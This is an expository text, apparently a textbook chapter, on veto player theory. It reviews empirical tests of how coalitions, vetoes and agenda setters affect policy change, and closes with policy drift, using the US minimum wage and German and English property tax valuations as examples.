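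*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) describes mixed results from other tests. Amie Kreppel found that Italian governments with more parties passed fewer laws between the 1950s and the 1990s, but her count included minor laws as well as important ones. In Ireland, Richard Conley and Marija Bekafigo found only a marginal effect of ideological range on the number of significant bills between 1949 and 2000. Bernhard Boockmann studied whether 17 industrialised democracies ratified 52 international labour conventions and found no support for the theory. Michael Becher's results were more favourable. He studied labour market reforms in 20 democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players limited what ministers could do with their power to set the agenda.

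Tests on budgets have also tended to support the theory. Tsebelis and Eric Chang studied 19 mostly rich countries from 1973 to 1990 and found fewer changes to budgets where veto players were further apart. Budgets suit such tests better than labour law does, because last year's spending gives a fairly clear status quo.

### Tax cuts after 1986

Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger looked for a moment when many governments had the same reason to change a policy. In 1986 the United States cut its income tax rates as part of a tax reform, and many people believed that other rich countries would have to follow. If the pressure was about equal everywhere, the size of each country's tax cut should show how easily its government could act. Hallerberg and Basinger found that countries with more than one veto player cut their rates less than countries with only one.

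They recorded only whether a country had one veto player or several, not how far apart the players were. Tsebelis defends this choice by arguing that a single party has an ideological range of zero, while a coalition of four parties need not have a wider range than a coalition of two.

Tsebelis also noted that the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand cut taxes about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives did in Britain. Ganghof asks why parties of the left would do this, since they did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich. He answers that finance ministers had changed their minds about how high tax rates would affect their economies. If that brought left and right closer together across countries, it probably also brought coalition partners within each country closer together, leaving them little reason to veto each other's tax cuts.

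The number of vetoes could lose its importance even if the parties stayed equally far apart. Suppose the company tax rate is 50 percent and two parties, each with a veto, want 48 and 52. They can't agree on any change. Then a shock makes both want a rate 10 points lower, so they now want 38 and 42. Governing alone, one party would cut the rate to 38 and the other to 42. If they govern together, they can agree on a rate in between, so the second veto hardly affects the size of the cut.

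Ganghof reports his own evidence that preferences did converge within countries and that the number of veto players was irrelevant. He also thinks Australia is a poor example of a government free to act alone, because its Senate could reject tax bills even though it couldn't amend them. The 1986 reform made the pressure on different countries more similar, which the labour law test could not do. But the stronger such a shock is, the less veto players have to disagree about, and the harder it is to measure which changes their disagreements prevent.

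### Thousands of reforms in Western Europe

Angelova and colleagues collected a much larger sample of about 5,600 important reform measures on welfare, labour, taxes and the economy in 13 countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. They found these in more than 1,000 country reports, most of them from the Economist Intelligence Unit, which informs businesses about political and economic conditions. They counted only specific changes, such as a new five-day qualification period for unemployment benefits, and excluded vague statements, such as a report that a government had "started to fight" unemployment. If a law made several changes, they counted each one separately.

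Party positions came from election manifestos, which change from one election to the next. The main analysis compared years within the same country, so permanent differences between countries, such as a strong second chamber, could not produce the result. The average government made just under 18 reforms a year, and yearly totals ranged from 1 to 52.

Over 291 country-years, ideological range had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. Governments did make about 26 percent more reforms in years when the economy shrank and about a fifth fewer in election years. The election effect doesn't fit well with a theory in which parties care only about policy, since an approaching election shouldn't change which policies they prefer.

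Governments also made more reforms when their positions were further from those of the governments of the previous four years. The predicted number rose from about 18 a year at the smallest distance to about 25 at the largest. Angelova and colleagues treat this as evidence that parties change policies they dislike, but it also fits veto player theory. A government that differs sharply from its predecessors probably inherits policies far from what its members want, and the winset is usually larger when the status quo is further away. But the positions of recent governments are only a rough guide to the status quo, because many laws in force may be much older.

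### Why the type of government matters

Ideological range did have an effect in minimal winning coalitions, which lose their majority if any member party leaves. Their predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year at the narrowest range to about 14 at the widest.

A parliament of 100 seats shows why these coalitions might be different. If parties with 40 and 15 seats govern together, they need each other's votes to pass a law, but nobody else's. If a party with 10 seats joins them, it can vote against a bill or leave the government, and the other two will still have a majority with 55 seats. If the party with 40 seats governs alone, it needs at least 11 votes from other parties for every law.

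The distance between governing parties is therefore a good measure of the obstacles to change only when the parties with 40 and 15 seats govern together. If the party with 10 seats joins them, the measured distance may increase, even though the other two don't need its votes. When the party with 40 seats governs alone, the measured distance is zero, even though it can't pass anything without help.

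The political scientist Kaare Strøm doubts that Tsebelis should count small, dispensable parties with extreme views as veto players. These parties have few other coalitions to join, so the larger parties have little reason to believe their threats to resign. For minority governments, Luigi Curini and Francesco Zucchini also counted the opposition parties that supported the cabinet as veto players, which made their model of Italian lawmaking considerably more accurate.

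There was a good reason to expect a difference between types of government, and Tsebelis had found a similar one in his labour law data. Range had a negative effect for every type of government there, but the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning coalitions. This makes it less of a worry that the difference appeared only because the data were divided in enough ways to find a group of cases that fits the theory.

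The result still limits what the theory can explain. Only about half of the country-years had a minimal winning government, and treating those separately raised the share of variation the statistical model explained from about 30 percent to 31. Counting reforms also gives a small change to employment rules the same weight as a large one, whereas Tsebelis's theory is about significant changes, so a divided coalition that passed one sweeping pension reform would look less productive than a united one that passed ten minor measures.

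### Coalitions with a written agreement

A later dataset covers 6,664 economic reforms by 150 coalition governments in 11 Western European countries from 1978 to 2017. Coalitions that published a written agreement when they took office made about 22 percent more reforms than those that did not, after accounting for ideological range, the state of the economy and how long each coalition lasted.

The difference was largest among minimal winning coalitions with distant partners. Without an agreement, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 50 per government when the parties were close together to about 10 when they were far apart. With an agreement, it stayed between 40 and 50 whatever the distance.

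Party leaders who negotiate before taking office can trade concessions across a whole programme, and they may give way on policy in return for a place in the government. A party that then breaks the published agreement risks its reputation with future partners. These results therefore fit the bargaining view better than they fit a simple count of vetoes. But they also support Tsebelis, because where partners had no such agreement, reforms fell steeply as the distance between them grew.

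The agreements may not explain the whole difference, because parties that trust each other are probably more likely both to write an agreement and to pass reforms together. Coalitions with and without agreements had about the same average ideological range, so those that signed were not simply closer in their views. But a left-right scale doesn't measure trust. Among minority coalitions, an agreement made no clear difference at any level of ideological conflict. That makes sense, because those governments also need votes from parties that never signed.

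### Reform after communism

Evidence from Eastern Europe is harder to fit with the simple theory. In 1998 Joel Hellman argued that countries moving from communism to a market economy changed their policies more when they had more parties in government. Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, argue that an extra veto player could make change more likely if the veto players agree on the direction of change and the added player can set the agenda. They found support for this in a study of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

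Adding a veto player still doesn't enlarge the winset, but these findings are evidence against using the number of veto players to predict how much policy will change. In the early 1990s, many of the new parties in these countries wanted to replace the existing economic system, so even a government of several parties could agree on many changes.

In *Veto Players and Government Productivity in Central Eastern Europe*, Bergman, Bäck and Müller assemble more than 3,500 reforms from eight formerly communist countries, from the transition until 2015. They compare veto players with two other explanations, economic crises and changes in the government's ideology. The region had plenty of both, which makes a separate effect of vetoes hard to detect. The data also make it possible to compare policymaking before and after countries joined the European Union.

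### Constitutional amendments

The theory is hard to test on ordinary laws because researchers must judge which parties really have a veto. For constitutional amendments, the constitution usually states who must approve the change and by what majority. Tsebelis has used these rules to measure constitutional rigidity, or how hard a constitution is to amend, in 103 democracies. His measure draws on the number of bodies that must agree and the majorities they need.

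Tsebelis predicts that countries with flexible constitutions will vary widely in how much they amend them. Ordinary statistical tests are not well suited to checking this because they mainly compare averages. Suppose five countries with rigid constitutions have passed 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 significant amendments, and five with flexible ones have passed 0, 0, 1, 5 and 9. The flexible group has a higher average, but two of its members have passed no significant amendments. In this example, we can predict the number of amendments fairly accurately only when the constitution is rigid.

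In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis therefore applied a heteroskedastic model to 94 democracies. This kind of model estimates how both the average outcome and the spread of outcomes change with rigidity. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a publisher of political science textbooks, low rigidity was necessary but not sufficient for significant amendments. The model also fitted better when he concentrated on the more significant amendments. That is encouraging for the theory, because a trivial correction to the text may face little opposition even under strict rules.

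*Changing the Rules* (Tsebelis 2025) again reports that more rigid constitutions have fewer and less significant amendments, and that countries with such constitutions differ less from one another in this respect. Supporting evidence also comes from outside the established democracies. In 41 African countries between 1990 and 2020, constitutional stability depended on veto players, but also on how old the parties were and how much their votes shifted between elections.

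These results count against the view, held by some scholars, that institutions have little or no effect on how often countries amend their constitutions. They are less informative about the effect of distance between the players' preferences, because Tsebelis based his measure on the amendment rules and not on what the players want. Two countries with identical rules get the same score even if the parties disagree far more in one than in the other. Causation is also uncertain, because a country that wants its basic rules to last may choose a strict amendment procedure but might have rarely amended its constitution under an easier one too.

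### Counting the reforms that fail

All the tests of laws and reforms so far count only successes, so they can't distinguish a government that tried to change a policy and failed from one that never tried. Djankov and colleagues collected 3,590 attempted reforms, including those that failed. The attempts date from 2005 to 2022 and concern business regulation, such as the rules for starting a company, paying taxes or dismissing workers. Overall, 71 percent succeeded.

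Djankov and colleagues sort the reforms by how much approval they needed. Legal reforms required an act of parliament. Administrative reforms required a decree or an order within a ministry, agency or court. Technological reforms, such as electronic registration for new companies, usually needed neither. The table shows how often each type succeeded in the richer half of the countries and in the poorer half.

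| Type of reform | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | 95% | 56% |
| Administrative | 79% | 43% |
| Legal | 80% | 54% |

The high success rate of technological reforms in rich countries fits the idea that vetoes prevent change. So does the fact that legislatures stopped 55 percent of the failed legal reforms but only 4 percent of the failed administrative ones.

The clearest sign that vetoes affect policy comes from reforms to how courts enforce contracts. Judges succeeded with 84 percent of the reforms they proposed, while the executive branch succeeded with only 39 percent, and the courts stopped most of those that failed. Judges may have proposed milder changes than ministers did, but a gap this large suggests that a reform is much more likely to succeed when the body that can veto it is also the one proposing it.

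Other parts of the data don't fit well with the idea that each extra approval makes failure more likely. Legal reforms succeeded about as often as administrative ones in rich countries and more often in poor ones, even though only legal reforms have to get through parliament. Part of the explanation is that a single government can contain several vetoes. For example, a finance ministry may want to simplify tax payments, but an independent tax authority has to carry out the change and can block it. The executive branch stopped 115 of the 119 administrative tax reforms that failed.

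Technological and legal reforms differ in more than the number of approvals they need. Fewer people are likely to fight an online tax form than a law that makes it easier to dismiss workers. Technological reforms were also more common in rich countries, where every type of reform succeeded more often. Over the whole sample, technological reforms succeeded 16 percentage points more often than legal ones, but the gap fell to about 4 points once Djankov and colleagues adjusted for national income and for which branch proposed the reform.

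The difference between rich and poor countries is a bigger problem for any explanation based on vetoes alone. The richer half completed 84 percent of the 2,214 reforms they attempted, while the poorer half completed 51 percent of 1,376. Poor countries don't obviously have more bodies with a formal veto. Yet their executives stopped 25 percent of technological reforms, compared with 3 percent in rich countries, even though such reforms usually don't need a minister's decision. Some of this gap may exist because rich countries can compensate the losers more cheaply or have more capable administrations.

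Rich countries may also succeed more often because they attempt easier reforms. On average, their successful reforms changed the regulations less than those in poor countries did. A country that passes many small reforms could still find it hard to pass a large one, and Tsebelis's theory is mainly about large reforms.

The success rates also leave out some failures. If a government proposed the same reform three times and passed it on the third attempt, Djankov and colleagues recorded one success and no failures. Their data can't include reforms that nobody proposed because they seemed hopeless. Suppose a minister has ten ideas and knows parliament would reject four of them. If she proposes only the other six and they all pass, her success rate is 100 percent, even though parliament's veto has prevented four changes.

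### What a decisive test would need

Tsebelis, König and Debus (2010), in *Veto Players, Reform Processes and Policy Change*, treat reform as the result of who can block it, what those players want and where the status quo lies. Most of the tests measure who can block reform reasonably well, but measure preferences and the status quo poorly. A better test would use a policy that researchers can place on a scale, and find out what each party wants before the vote.

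The notice that employers must give before dismissing a worker would be a suitable test case. Suppose the law requires eight weeks, and two parties about to govern together want four weeks and six. Under the theory, they could agree on anything between four weeks and eight. A cut to five weeks would fit the theory, and a cut to three would count against it. Leaving the law alone would prove little, because under the theory parties don't have to make every change they could agree on.

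The theory makes a sharper prediction if one party wants four weeks and the other wants ten. The existing eight weeks lies between their ideal points, so the theory predicts no change, and any change would be evidence against it. Researchers could learn more from a few dozen cases like this than from thousands of reforms whose status quo is unknown.

Researchers would also need a record of what the parties tried to do, including bills that a minister dropped after a coalition partner objected in private. A government that tried and failed five times to change the notice period and one that never considered it would both leave it at eight weeks, but only the first would be evidence of a veto. Interviews with ministers and officials might also reveal some ideas they never proposed because they expected a refusal.

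The same records could help to test the rival views. Suppose the party that wanted four weeks and the party that wanted ten agreed on six, and the party that wanted ten got more money for retraining in return. A deal across issues would explain that change better than the parties' positions on notice periods. If a minority government proposed six weeks and an opposition party that wanted five voted it down, the opposition party probably had a reason other than the notice period.

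## Is stable policy moderate policy?

Vetoes tend to keep policy near where it already is, so a stable policy is moderate only if it started that way or something moves it towards the centre. Suppose public opinion centres on 50, existing policy is at 90, and players at 30 and 85 must both agree to any change. The player at 30 would accept any cut, but the player at 85 would accept nothing below 80, so policy stays at 80 or above, far from the centre of public opinion.

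A single decision-maker at 50 would move this policy to 50. But one at 95 would move a policy of 50 to 95, a change the players at 30 and 85 would have blocked.

The comparison is closer when power changes hands. If parties at 30 and 70 take turns governing alone, policy alternates between 30 and 70, and a citizen at 50 is always 20 points away. If each party has a veto and policy starts at 70, it stays there, and she is still 20 points away. She avoids the swings in policy, but a citizen at 30 never gets the policy he prefers. If policy starts somewhere between 30 and 70, the vetoes keep it there, closer to the citizen at 50 than either party's own policy would be. If it starts outside that range, the result also depends on who makes the proposal.

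### Who writes the proposal

When the winset contains several policies, the agenda setter can choose the one they like best. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of this power in 1978. In their model, one side knows what the other wants and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021, *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*).

Some American school boards need voters to approve their budgets. Suppose the median voter wants spending of 40 and the board wants 100. If the voters say no, spending goes to a default level.

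| Default | What the voter prefers to it | Resulting budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0, below 80 | just under 80 |
| 20 | above 20, below 60 | just under 60 |
| 40 | nothing | 40 |
| 60 | above 20, below 60 | 60, because the board won't propose a cut |

If the default *q* is below the voter's ideal point *v*, the board can get almost 2*v* − *q*. The voter gains almost nothing, because the outcome is nearly as far above *v* as the default was below it. The worse the default is for her, the more the board can get. A board that could choose the default would therefore want the schools to close if the vote failed.

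The setter's advantage shrinks as the winset shrinks. Suppose the default is 0 and a town council must also approve the budget. If the council's ideal point is 25, it will accept anything below 50, so the board gets just under 50 instead of 80, which is much closer to what the median voter wants. If the council's ideal point is 10, the board gets just under 20, which is less than the median voter wants. The extra veto reduces the board's power in both cases, but how moderate the result is depends on the council's ideal point.

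A setter near the centre doesn't need this restraint, because a board that wanted 45 would propose 45. Tsebelis points out that the names of systems can mislead people about who sets the agenda. In presidential systems the legislature usually writes the bill and the president accepts or vetoes it, while in parliamentary systems the government writes most bills and parliament rarely changes them much.

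Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to referendums that citizens can start by collecting signatures. If groups can pay people to collect signatures, rich groups have an advantage. A group that spends heavily to change a policy probably wants one far from it, on the other side of the voters' centre, so he expects policy to swing from one extreme to the other. Relying on volunteers should reduce this danger, because a question would reach the ballot only if many people felt strongly about it. But on a polarized subject such as abortion, both extremes could find enough volunteers. He did not test these predictions.

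### When the setter has to guess or can try again

A setter who doesn't know what the veto player wants may have to give up much of this advantage. Suppose Congress wants to spend 100 on a new programme, existing spending is 0, and the president's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If Congress sends a bill for exactly 100, the president will sign it only if his ideal point is above 50, so half the time spending stays at 0. If the bill allows any amount up to 100, he will sign it and spend what he likes. Average spending is 50 either way, but the flexible bill removes the risk of getting nothing.

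Kartik and colleagues prove that this kind of freedom is the setter's best offer if the veto player's ideal point is never more likely to be at a position closer to the setter's than at one closer to the status quo. The veto player then often gets exactly the policy she wants, which is moderate only if she is. If the setter thinks she probably agrees with it, it has less reason to offer her a choice.

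A setter may also learn from a refusal. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) describes a tactic called leapfrogging. Suppose the school board still wants 100 and the default is 0, but the voter's ideal point could be either 40 or 60. The board could offer just under 80, which she would accept in either case. Or it could start with an offer just under 20. A voter at 40 would accept, because she expects the board to ask for 100 next. A voter at 60 would refuse, because 100 is no further from her ideal point than 20 is. The board would learn from her refusal that she is at 60, and could then insist on 100, which she prefers to 0.

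If the chance that she is at 60 is 90 percent, leapfrogging gets the board about 92 on average instead of 80. Leapfrogging is better for the board only if that chance is above 75 percent. The same kind of bargaining also has another equilibrium, in which the setter starts with high demands and backs down quickly, so the veto player gets roughly her ideal policy unless her views are extreme. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

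### How a setter can lead a majority

Agenda control can be even more powerful when no voter has a veto. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies an agenda setter who makes several proposals in turn. Each proposal faces a majority vote against the winner of the previous vote. The voters look ahead, and the setter can't commit in advance to later proposals.

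In one example there are four possible policies, and the setter ranks them W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst. These voters would produce the majorities in the example:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Dana | Z, W, X, Y |
| Eli | X, Y, Z, W |
| Fay | Y, Z, W, X |

The existing policy is Z, and there are three rounds. The setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and a majority approves each one. The result is W, although all three voters would rather have kept Z.

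We can explain these votes by working backward from the last round. In that round, the setter will offer the policy she likes best among those that can win, so if X is in place it will be replaced by W, Y by X, and Z by Y. By the same reasoning, with two rounds left, Y eventually leads to W and Z to X. In the opening round, approving Y therefore leads to W, while keeping Z for now leads to X. Dana and Fay prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. They can't keep Z for good, because a majority would later vote to replace it.

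Ali, Bernheim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the choice is "manipulable", meaning that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policy involves three or more separate issues, but it usually fails with one or two. A setter can make it hold by adding local projects or payments to a bill. The result also depends on a deadline. In other models, unlimited chances to reconsider greatly weaken the setter.

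Adding payments doesn't guarantee this power if someone has a veto. Dana could use a veto to keep Z, her favourite. That would protect all three voters from W, but it would also keep Z in place if Z were an extreme policy that most citizens disliked.

### When the veto player can't judge the proposal

So far, the veto player has always known whether a proposal was good for her. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) examines what happens when she may not know. In its example, a proposer privately knows of eight workable policies and can propose one. A policy with value *x* gives him *x* and the veto player 2 − *x*, while the status quo gives both of them 0. The values are random and average 1. About 86 percent are below 2, so most of the policies would benefit both sides.

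If the responder could never evaluate a proposal, the proposer would always put forward the policy with the highest *x*. With three policies to choose from, the highest *x* averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, so the responder gains a little on average and should accept. Giving the proposer a fourth good policy to choose from raises the average to about 2.08, and she should refuse the one he picks.

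Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that she can evaluate the proposal. If she approved every proposal she couldn't evaluate, he would propose harmful policies too often. If she refused them all, he would gain nothing from proposing harmful policies, so she would do better to approve. In the only equilibrium, she approves about 17 percent of the proposals she can't evaluate. He then proposes a harmful policy only if it is worth at least about three times as much to him as the best policy that also benefits her.

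About 84 percent of his proposals would benefit both sides, yet only 34 percent of all proposals pass. Both sides would do better if he had less freedom:

| How the proposer selects a policy | His average gain | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| As he likes | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| At random | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Only from policies that benefit both, if he can bind himself | 1.47 | 0.53 |

As the number of policies grows, almost every proposal benefits both sides, but the share that passes falls towards 25 percent. At that point the responder approves almost only the proposals she can evaluate. Requiring the proposer to offer two policies can help, but when there are eight or more policies to choose from, the requirement lowers the approval rate from about a third to about a quarter.

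Ali, Mihm and Siga suggest that this kind of suspicion helped to defeat Theresa May's Brexit deal, which the British parliament rejected three times. Many members asked why the European Union had chosen to offer those terms. They also had many objections to the terms themselves, so the case is only an illustration. But in the model, an extreme policy can survive even when someone has proposed a moderate alternative that would suit everyone.

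### Deficits and inflation

Government deficits can be used to test whether vetoes preserve existing policy or push it in a particular direction. Some economists expect more veto players to mean more overspending. Suppose five governing parties each represent a fifth of taxpayers, and each has a project that costs 100 and is worth 30 to its own supporters. Those supporters pay only 20 of the cost, so each party wants its project. If all five go ahead, every group gets a benefit of 30 and pays 100.

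Tsebelis, by contrast, expects many veto players to keep deficits near where they were:

| Past deficits | If many players preserve policy | If many players overspend |
|---|---|---|
| High | deficits stay high | deficits stay high or rise |
| Low | deficits stay low | deficits rise |

A country like Italy, with many veto players and high deficits, fits both the claim that veto players raise deficits and the claim that they preserve existing ones. Switzerland helps distinguish the two claims because it also has many veto players but had low deficits. Tsebelis reports that the political scientist Robert Franzese found support for the second claim. In his findings, rich countries with many veto players kept their existing deficits, while single-party governments could raise or lower theirs.

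Franzese argues in *Macroeconomic Policies of Developed Democracies* that divided governments adjust policy more slowly, which multiplies the long-run effect of economic shocks on debt. Suppose a recession opens a deficit of 4 percent of national income. Ignoring interest and growth, a government that closes half of the remaining gap each year borrows 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, or 8 percent in total, while one that closes a tenth each year borrows 40 percent.

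This makes the two claims harder to separate than Tsebelis suggests. After the trade shocks of the 1970s, slow adjustment alone could have made divided governments look like overspenders. Countries that started with low deficits, such as Switzerland, help separate the claims, but Switzerland is only one country, and its voters can reject laws in referendums.

Treisman (2000), in *Decentralization and Inflation*, studied a much larger sample of 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. He found no clear relationship between decentralization and the level of inflation. But inflation relative to other countries changed less in politically decentralized countries. Compared with unitary states, where regions have less independent power, inflation in federations tended to rise more slowly if it started low and faster if it started high.

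Treisman explains the faster-rising inflation by suggesting that federal systems may lock in whatever monetary policy they already have. Inflation can keep changing while the policy stays the same. He also found evidence that political decentralization preserved a central bank's level of independence in practice, whether high or low. It had a similar effect on how strictly national governments limited regional borrowing and spending.

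Tsebelis regards Franzese's and Treisman's findings as crucial tests that support his theory over the overspending claim. They are good evidence against the idea that many veto players always produce loose policy, but weaker evidence that vetoes caused the continuity. Most of the low-inflation countries were rich and most of the high-inflation countries were poor, so the two groups differed in much besides inflation. Regional governments also rarely vote on interest rates, so federalism is a rough measure of who can veto monetary policy.

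### Smaller swings or a different average

Treisman's results show why a test needs to measure change as well as levels. Suppose one country's deficit varies between 0 and 6 percent of national income and another's varies between 2 and 4. Both average 3 percent, so comparing averages would not show that the second country's deficit is more stable.

Public spending in 33 parliamentary democracies between 1972 and 2000 fits the stability claim better than the overspending one. Coalition governments tended to keep spending as it was, while single-party governments were more likely to adjust their budgets to the state of public finances.

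German budgets show the same tendency within one country. Kathleen Bawn separated spending the Social Democrats favoured from spending the Christian Democrats favoured. Tsebelis reports that spending on the Social Democrats' priorities rose significantly after they joined a coalition with the Christian Democrats in 1966. It then stayed constant in 1969, when they began leading the government in coalition with the Free Democrats. Bawn expected the Free Democrats to resist higher spending, so their veto could explain why the change of leadership made so little difference.

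A stronger veto doesn't reliably lower average spending. Many American governors can strike single items from a budget, and many studies find that this power has little effect on how much states spend. One possible reason is that parties tacitly agree to let each other's projects through.

Smaller policy swings can have drawbacks as well as benefits. In the model from *Adjustments in Different Government Systems* (2004), a government with one decision-maker responds to shocks too often, while governments that need wider consent may fail to respond when they should. A citizen who dislikes swings might still want policy to change after a banking crisis.

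Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, question whether countries have to choose between stable and adaptable policy. They call a policy stable if it changes only in response to economic shocks, a narrower definition than Tsebelis's, and adaptable if it responds to those shocks well. Across countries, they found no sign that more stable policies were less adaptable, or that more veto players meant less adaptability. Chile's policies, for example, were both more stable and more adaptable than Argentina's.

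Like Andersson and Lindvall, they suggest that parties behave differently when they expect to share power again. A government that might lose all its influence at the next election has a reason to make its policies very hard to reverse, even if the country may later need to change them. If more parties have vetoes, each is more likely to have one in future too, so it has less need to protect today's policy from reversal. This could reduce partisan swings without preventing useful changes. The lack of a relationship across countries doesn't prove this explanation, however, because poor measures of adaptability could also produce that result.

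### When vetoes pull policy towards the centre

Players on opposite sides of the centre can produce a moderate policy if they both dislike the existing one enough, as in the earlier example of a president at 70 and a legislature at 30. The outcome still depends on who makes the proposal. If policy is at 95, the legislature would propose moving it to just over 45, but the president would propose moving it only to 70. Some evidence on budget cuts fits the idea that both sides must dislike the status quo, because rising borrowing costs seem, up to a point, to reduce the deadlock that veto players cause over cutting deficits.

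The veto players also have to be on both sides of the public's centre, which is what voters try to arrange in Alesina and Rosenthal's balancing model. If public opinion centres on 50 but the veto players are at 75 and 90, they can agree to move a policy of 50 to somewhere between 75 and 90, and their vetoes will then keep it there.

A veto player at the centre may not keep policy moderate if all it has is a veto. Suppose governments that prefer policies at 10 and 90 alternate in power, and a president who prefers 50 can reject their bills but can't amend them. If policy is at 90, the government at 10 can propose 11, and the president accepts because 11 is slightly closer to 50 than 90 is. The next government can then propose 88, which is slightly closer still, so policy swings almost the full distance between the two governments.

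The swings shrink and then stop if the president accepts only bills that are at least 10 points closer to 50 than the current policy. Policy then goes from 90 to 20, 70, 40 and finally 50, where it stays. It would move to 50 at once if the president could rewrite the bills.

France's Constitutional Council came close to having that power. As control of parliament passed between left and right, the Council moderated both, according to research by Alec Stone that Tsebelis cites. Governing majorities ended up copying the Council's exact wording into their laws so that it wouldn't strike the laws down.

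## What happens when the world changes and the rule does not

Policy drift is a change in what a policy does because the world has changed while the rule has not. It can move a policy away from the centre without anyone voting to move it. For example, if a law sets a sum of money, that sum stays the same until the veto players agree to change it, but its effect changes as prices change.

The political scientist Jacob Hacker made the idea prominent in research on the welfare state. Many researchers believed that welfare states had changed little since the 1970s because their main programmes had survived. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, agreed that most American programmes had resisted cuts, but argued that they left people exposed to more and more of the risks they faced. *Layering and Drift* (2005), a blog post about his work, highlights his point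 that programmes are more vulnerable to drift if they work through tax breaks. For example, the American government gives tax relief on employer-provided health insurance. If employers stop offering it, fewer people are covered, even though the tax law has not changed.

Drift happens when a rule stays the same while conditions change, as when prices double and the minimum wage stays where it was. Repeal, unlike drift, needs the veto players' consent. Congress would be repealing the minimum wage if it abolished it. In conversion, officials, judges or others put an old rule to a new use, as when a court decides that the existing wage law does not protect delivery riders. Hacker, Kathleen Thelen and Paul Pierson describe drift and conversion as hidden forms of change, because the text can stay the same in both. According to *Three Routes to Pension Reform* (2010), many industrial countries have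 changed their pensions in such gradual ways, or by adding new schemes to old ones, without discarding the old system.

Real cases can be hard to classify as drift or conversion. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) gives the American tax treatment of "carried interest" as an example of drift. The rule originally encouraged investment in real estate, but private equity managers now use it to pay a lower tax rate on their fees. This is arguably conversion too, since the managers found a new use for the rule.

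### The American minimum wage

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 24, 2009, according to the Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage*. The Week's *Can anyone live on $7.25 an hour?* (2026) reported that it was still $7.25 in December 2026.

The Consumer Price Index, on which the 1982–84 average is 100, rose from 215.351 in July 2009 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2009) to 337.511 in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The $7.25 minimum wage is therefore now worth $4.63 in July 2009 dollars (7.25 × 215.351 ÷ 337.511), a loss of 36 percent. To keep up with prices, it would have had to rise to $11.36.

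| Month | Price index | $7.25 in July 2009 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 215.351 | $7.25 |
| July 2016 | 240.628 | $6.49 |
| January 2021 | 261.582 | $5.97 |
| October 2026 | 337.511 | $4.63 |

About half of the minimum wage's loss in value came after January 2021, when inflation picked up, according to monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Congress left the wage unchanged both before and after that date, but its inaction reduced the wage's value much faster once inflation rose.

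The loss in value doesn't measure how many people the drift has hurt. The Week quotes Michael Saltsman, an opponent of raising the wage, who points out that only about 0.1 percent of hourly workers earn $7.25 and concludes that market forces have made the figure irrelevant. The share is also low because 30 states have set higher minimums. The federal figure still applies in the other 20, home to about 129 million people, but most employers there pay more than it requires, so the law now raises hardly anyone's pay directly.

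*The Federal Minimum Wage Has Been Basically Repealed* (Bolt, 2026) describes the minimum's loss of practical effect as repeal without Congress "lifting a finger". But an employer who pays $6 an hour is still breaking the law, and the minimum would matter again if market wages fell far enough.

### Old property values in Germany and England

Until 2025, German local property tax relied on official values from 1964 in the west and 1935 in the east. The law had originally called for regular revaluations, but governments kept putting them off. Prices rose much more in some neighbourhoods than in others, so two owners could pay similar tax on homes of very different value. Reform needed the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states, and the states disagreed about the formula. Parliament changed the law in 2019, after the Constitutional Court struck down the old valuations.

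Policy can drift, meaning that a rule stays the same while the world changes, even where there are few veto players. In England, council tax still depends on what homes were worth, or would have been worth, in April 1991. The government planned a revaluation for 2007 but postponed it in 2005, although it had a majority and could have gone ahead. Wales did revalue its homes, and many more moved up a tax band than down, so English ministers had good reason to fear complaints. Drift therefore doesn't prove that a veto player blocked change, because a government that can act alone may still choose not to make some people worse off.

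### How drift fits into the geometry

Tsebelis's theory can include drift if we separate the rule from its outcome. Callander and Krehbiel write the outcome as *x* = *p* + *ω*, where *p* is the rule and *ω* is the state of the world. The players care about *x* but can only vote on *p*.

Suppose two veto players want outcomes of 50 and 60, and the current rule yields 55. A shock then lowers the outcome to 52. The player at 60 wants to raise it again, but the player at 50 is happier than before and refuses. If the shock lowers the outcome to 45 instead, both want it higher. They can then agree to raise it almost to its original level of 55, but no further, because the player at 50 likes 55 no better than 45.

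If the two players want 40 and 70, an outcome of 45 is still inside the core, so they do not change it. The table gives the highest outcome both players would accept after different shocks.

| Outcome after the shock | Players at 50 and 60 | Players at 40 and 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 (no change) | 52 (no change) |
| 48 | just under 52 | 48 (no change) |
| 45 | just under 55 | 45 (no change) |
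| 35 | just under 65 | just under 45 |

Vetoes protect the text of a rule, but its effect can still change when circumstances do. Veto players whose preferences are far apart make the law more stable, but they can make its results less stable because they leave larger shocks uncorrected. Judging whether vetoes make life predictable therefore requires looking at outcomes as well as laws.

The table also implies that a mild shock can do more lasting damage than a severe one. The player at 50 accepts only a small repair after a fall to 48, but a fall to 45 makes him unhappy enough to accept a larger one.

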